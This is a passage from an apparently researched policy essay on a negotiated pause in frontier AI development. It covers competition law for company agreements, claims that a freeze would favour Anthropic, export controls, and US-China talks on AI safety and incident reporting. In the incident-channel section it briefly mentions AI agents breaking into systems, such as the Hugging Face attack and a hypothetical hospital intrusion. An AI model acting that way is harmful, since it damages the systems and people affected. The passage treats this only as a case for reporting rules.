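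AI companies may have trouble defending a pause on the grounds that it would protect the public, whereas the carmakers' agreements harmed it, because the case for a pause is largely that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to consider a similar argument from a professional society that had stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society said price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that defendants could not avoid the law by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

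Some forms of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Companies can jointly ask Congress to slow them all down by law, since American law protects joint lobbying. Each can also decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did in November. They can usually agree on how to test a model, which is easier to defend than agreeing on when to build one. Anthropic's conditional promise falls somewhere in between, because "We would stop if you did" looks a little like an invitation to make an agreement, though a regulator would struggle to argue that a published essay on catastrophic risk was a secret cartel.

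The companies would need permission based on a statute, because White House approval alone would not protect them from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for fixing prices even if government officials had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can already approve voluntary agreements between competitors and give those who follow them a defence in competition cases. The government used the act in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But it is mainly meant for increasing supplies, which makes it a somewhat awkward fit for an agreement to hold something back, so a new law would be safer.

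Whatever form the permission takes, it would need to do at least the following:

- List the activities that companies may agree to stop, and set an end date.
- Exclude prices, customers, wages and hiring, so that the companies can't use the pause as cover for an ordinary cartel.
- Send sensitive information through evaluators or officials, because rivals that exchange training plans directly could use them to coordinate much else.
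- Protect the companies from private lawsuits and state prosecutors as well as federal ones. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and a customer who was waiting for a delayed model might sue.
- Let the government withdraw the permission if the pause collapses or a participant abuses it.

Developers that operate in Europe would need similar permission there. In China the government could presumably provide it quickly if it wanted the pause.

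A simpler solution is for each government to order its own companies to stop. A company that obeys an order isn't conspiring with anyone, so the problem mostly disappears. This is a strong practical argument for OpenAI's June position and suggests that Favaro and Clark gave governments too small a role when they described an agreement between developers.

### Does a freeze favour Anthropic?

A pause favours whoever is ahead when it starts. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each release a model every six months, three months apart, and each new model is the best available until the other company's next release. If a six-month pause begins just after an Anthropic release, Anthropic has the best model for nine months instead of three, which would help its sales. Anthropic made its proposal when it was arguably ahead, and in the same week that it filed to sell shares.

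Karpf makes this charge most forcefully. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that every step of the September plan benefits Anthropic. The government would require other companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, and Anthropic could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. Amodei, he writes, "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also expects embedded evaluators to be too close to the company to restrain it, because those on modest salaries would soon apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He would prefer regulators to use their existing powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

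Yao Xu and Guo Borui, researchers at Fudan University in China, had reached similar conclusions about Amodei's June essay. In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), they argued that talk of catastrophic risk advertises Anthropic's skill at managing it, which is useful to a company seeking investors. Anthropic had already paid for much of the testing it wanted to make compulsory, so a new rule would cost its competitors more.

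Delaying a flotation is a poor test of a company's sincerity, though. Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off its flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that on the same day OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise that much privately gives up little by waiting to sell shares to the public.

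A better reply is that a freeze would also hurt Anthropic. Investors value it for future growth, much of which depends on models it hasn't built, so a long pause would postpone much of the revenue they expect. Anthropic moved staff out of model-building in November, which is some evidence that it will accept a setback. But a pause would hurt its rivals too, and they would have the worse product while it lasted.

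Self-interest is a strong objection to terms that Anthropic writes but a weak one to the idea of a pause, because the danger of racing to build self-improving AI, if real, doesn't depend on which company profits from stopping. A fair test of any draft agreement is whether Anthropic would accept the same terms if OpenAI had released the best model the week before.

### Terms for developers that are behind

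One way to make a freeze fairer is to set a capability ceiling instead of a date. Developers could keep training until they matched the best existing model, then stop. The drafters should base the ceiling on models that existed when the talks began, or companies will rush to finish a more capable one before signing.

A ceiling is risky because several developers would be level by the end of the pause. In the racing model described earlier, the leader can be careful only because it is ahead, so a fairer pause could lead to a more reckless race. To offset this, the agreement would need staged limits on the restart. If the group included a Chinese developer, the American government would also have to accept that its companies were giving up their lead, which would be much harder to win support for in Washington than a freeze.

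The leader could compensate its rivals by publishing its methods for aligning and monitoring models, and by selling them access to its best model on the same terms as other customers. It could also put part of the extra profit it earns during the pause into a fund for evaluators and alignment research. It should not pay this money to its rivals, because paying competitors while they hold back their products is what competition law is chiefly meant to prevent.

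Some critics would still object that no agreement could work. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, responded to the essay within days. IGP (2026) repeated an argument it had published about a year and a half earlier, that an effective moratorium would need every government and every company in the computer industry to take part. In its view, many of them don't want a pause, none would welcome foreign inspectors, and each would have a strong incentive to cheat. It also argued that nobody could force a large country to stop cheating, even if inspectors caught it, and that an effective pause would require surveillance of computing all over the world.

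For now, a pause could begin with a few dozen companies and governments rather than every company, because frontier training depends on chips from a handful of factories. Nobody could force the Soviet Union to keep an arms treaty either, but the threat that the other side would resume building weapons was often enough to keep it in compliance. The warning about surveillance is more serious, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for frontier training, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips.

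IGP's best argument comes from its own attempt to promote a neutral international body for identifying who is behind cyberattacks. IGP found that everyone knew what such a body would have to do, and that the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it. If AI is similar, the Anthropic Institute could produce excellent research on verification without bringing about a pause.

### Seeking a deal while keeping a lead

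Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead of China and to reach an agreement with it. In November, Amodei restated the third step of his plan as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Those controls are American rules, in place since 2022, that restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. In June, he had called for democracies to tighten such controls together.

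In his September essay, as quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies avoid and might end up able to "militarily dominate democracies". On this view, democracies can slow down by no more than the length of their lead, and export controls lengthen that lead, which gives them more time for safety work.

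Suppose China is six months behind and export controls hold its developers to 80% of the current American speed. If American developers slow to the same speed, their lead stays at six months for as long as the controls work. If they stop completely, China catches up in seven and a half months (6 ÷ 0.8), compared with six months without controls. Export controls therefore help a country a lot if it wants to slow down slightly for a long time, but not much if it wants to stop. This fits Amodei's preference for pacing over a pause, but it also means the controls can't replace a deal if stopping turns out to be necessary.

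US export controls on chips could make a deal easier or harder. A chip shortage gives China a reason to negotiate, since the United States could offer to relax the controls. It also leaves fewer chips in China for inspectors to find. But a joint pause would freeze China in second place, which makes the pause worth less to it and cheating more attractive. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip factories, which it would have less reason to open to inspectors.

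Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has not shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. He asks what a country would lead in, and by how much, since a small advantage in models doesn't produce drones without factories, minerals and engineers. He also cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or attack American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. An overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". This is a problem for the plan, because a larger lead from export controls would let the United States be more careful but would also likely make China feel more threatened.

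The two aims would conflict less if the controls became part of the agreement. The United States could license advanced chips for sale to China on condition that they stay in registered data centres that inspectors can visit. China would get more computing power and the United States would know where it was. But China distrusts American chips that can be monitored. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and shutdown features in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that any existed. China might find it easier to accept inspectors and cameras that both countries had approved than a device that only an American company understood.

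### What China has said

The Fudan University article discusses Amodei's policy essay rather than the pause, but it gives a fair idea of how the June proposals looked to Chinese experts. Yao and Guo read his coalition of democracies and his support for export controls partly as an attempt to repair Anthropic's relationship with the Trump administration. They also noted that he wanted to ban only "the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons". If the aim were the long-term safety of humanity, they argued, the ban would also apply outside the United States. This is a good objection, and any Chinese negotiator could raise it against the rest of the plan.

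Official reactions were hostile at first. ChinaTechNews.com reports that the Chinese leadership and state-backed media criticised Amodei's warnings in September as fearmongering meant to help the United States, while Trump was calling fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. So each side suspected that a slowdown was a trick by the other. They can't both have been right about who would gain, and each might be reassured to learn that the other was suspicious too.

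By the end of the month, the tone in Beijing was warmer. Xi told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Guarding against misuse is easier to agree to than a pause, because it targets criminals and terrorists, while a pause would restrict the two countries' own companies. No Chinese official appears to have endorsed stopping frontier development or answered Anthropic's proposal directly.

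### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and discussed AI each time. They put very little of what they agreed in writing.

| Meeting | In the governments' written statements | Only spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No AI commitment | Trump said they had discussed cooperating on AI safety |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Xi's offer to guard against misuse together |
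| Shenzhen, November | No commitment to limit AI development | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions that use AI |

The September statements are the firmest. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". More importantly, the American text covers "SI" and the Chinese text covers "AI". Trump uses the two terms interchangeably, but most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, which does not exist yet. If an ordinary AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, an American official could justify staying silent by saying that it was not an "SI incident".

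Neither text would do much to settle the argument. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side must tell the other. The Hugging Face attack is a natural example to negotiate over. Each government could list the facts it would have wanted within 24 hours if the agents had belonged to the other country, such as whether they were still running and which systems they had reached. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree on a convention that specifies what a country must report about a nuclear accident, including its time, location and nature.

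A channel also works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The agreement should therefore name an office on each side that must reply, even briefly, within a fixed time.

The promise of cooperation was in doubt within days. On 2 October, a week after the summit, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders still agreed to set up "minimum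 guardrails" for AI, and that the United States had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the agreement on military AI to CNBC the next day, saying that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It covers far more decisions than the agreement President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, but commits the two countries to less. The 2024 agreement said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

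Even a written version would not by itself be a step towards a pause, because a country can keep humans in charge of its missiles and still build more capable models. The talks matter more for the habits and contacts they create. Officials who already meet to discuss incidents could also discuss what should trigger a pause, and they would know whom to call if that happened.

### Three routes to an agreement

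| Route | Who has to agree | What it could achieve first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies first | About five American developers, with legal permission | Common tests and waiting periods | Chinese developers are outside it |
| The United States and China first | Two governments | A joint halt at sites both can inspect | It depends on two leaders who have each suspected a trick |
| A wider treaty | Dozens of governments | Rules on chips that apply almost everywhere | Years of talks, and one holdout can delay it |

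The more parties a deal needs, the less likely it is to succeed. If each had an independent 70% chance of agreeing, a deal that needed two of them would succeed 49% of the time, one that needed five 17%, and one that needed ten 3%. Governments influence one another, so the chances are not independent, but a treaty that needs everybody to agree is still unlikely to succeed. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, and the United States and China are among the countries that haven't ratified it.

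Starting with the companies is quickest, and it would make American negotiators more believable when they ask another country to limit its developers, because American developers would already be under limits. Amodei's plan also puts cooperation within democracies before coordination with authoritarian states, though he does not insist on that order. But an agreement among American companies could not hold for long if Chinese developers kept catching up.

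The AI Futures Project would approach China much sooner, after an American pause. Lifland says the United States could then propose either the group's own Plan A, which includes shared research and negotiated bans, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which he calls Plan S. If the talks failed, the United States would fall back on Plan B, which combines slow development at home with efforts to slow China.

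Plan A conflicts with Anthropic's position more than the shared language of "pacing" suggests. Amodei wants an American lead, but Plan A would give away the part that comes from better algorithms. It would also give Chinese researchers access to American methods to build trust, whereas Amodei's June coalition would keep advanced technology from China. Most of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Using the lead to slow down at home might provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, but not the many years that Lifland expects to need, so Lifland thinks it is worth giving up some of the lead in exchange for a verified halt.

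Plan B complicates Plan A because Chinese officials can read both. If they know that failed talks would lead to an American effort to slow their country down, they have a reason to reach a deal, but also a reason to use the negotiating time to buy chips and prepare for that effort. The United States could reduce that risk by first asking for a short joint halt at a few known sites, with inspections from the first week, and leaving the larger bargain until both sides had seen the halt work.

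The most promising sequence is probably for the two governments to agree first and then invite everyone else. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began that way during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts in August 1967, other countries demanded changes, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, less than six years after the Cuban missile crisis.

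### What other countries would get

Most countries have no frontier developer to pause, but some could ruin an agreement between those that do. A Gulf state could host a large data centre for a company that wanted to escape the rules. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply equipment, processors and memory that frontier AI depends on, and would lose sales if the agreement limited new chips. Inspectors would need help from all of these countries.

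In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many of them complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. An AI agreement that let two countries keep the best models indefinitely would invite the same complaint, so the other members should have a stake in the end of the pause and a vote on it.

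Guaranteed access to existing models is probably the most valuable thing the two frontier powers could offer. In June, an American government order cut off customers worldwide from Anthropic's best models within days of a release. A country whose hospitals and tax offices run on a foreign model has good reason to want a written promise that this won't happen again, with advance notice and a right of appeal. The agreement could also provide computing time for scientific research at monitored sites and include experts from each region among the evaluators.

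Chip-producing countries would want money or guaranteed orders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, handled a similar problem well. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for by richer members helped them switch. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

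An AI agreement could copy the trade rule by allowing sales of advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections. The restrictions the United States now uses to hold China back would then apply equally to anyone outside the agreement, and China would have helped write them.
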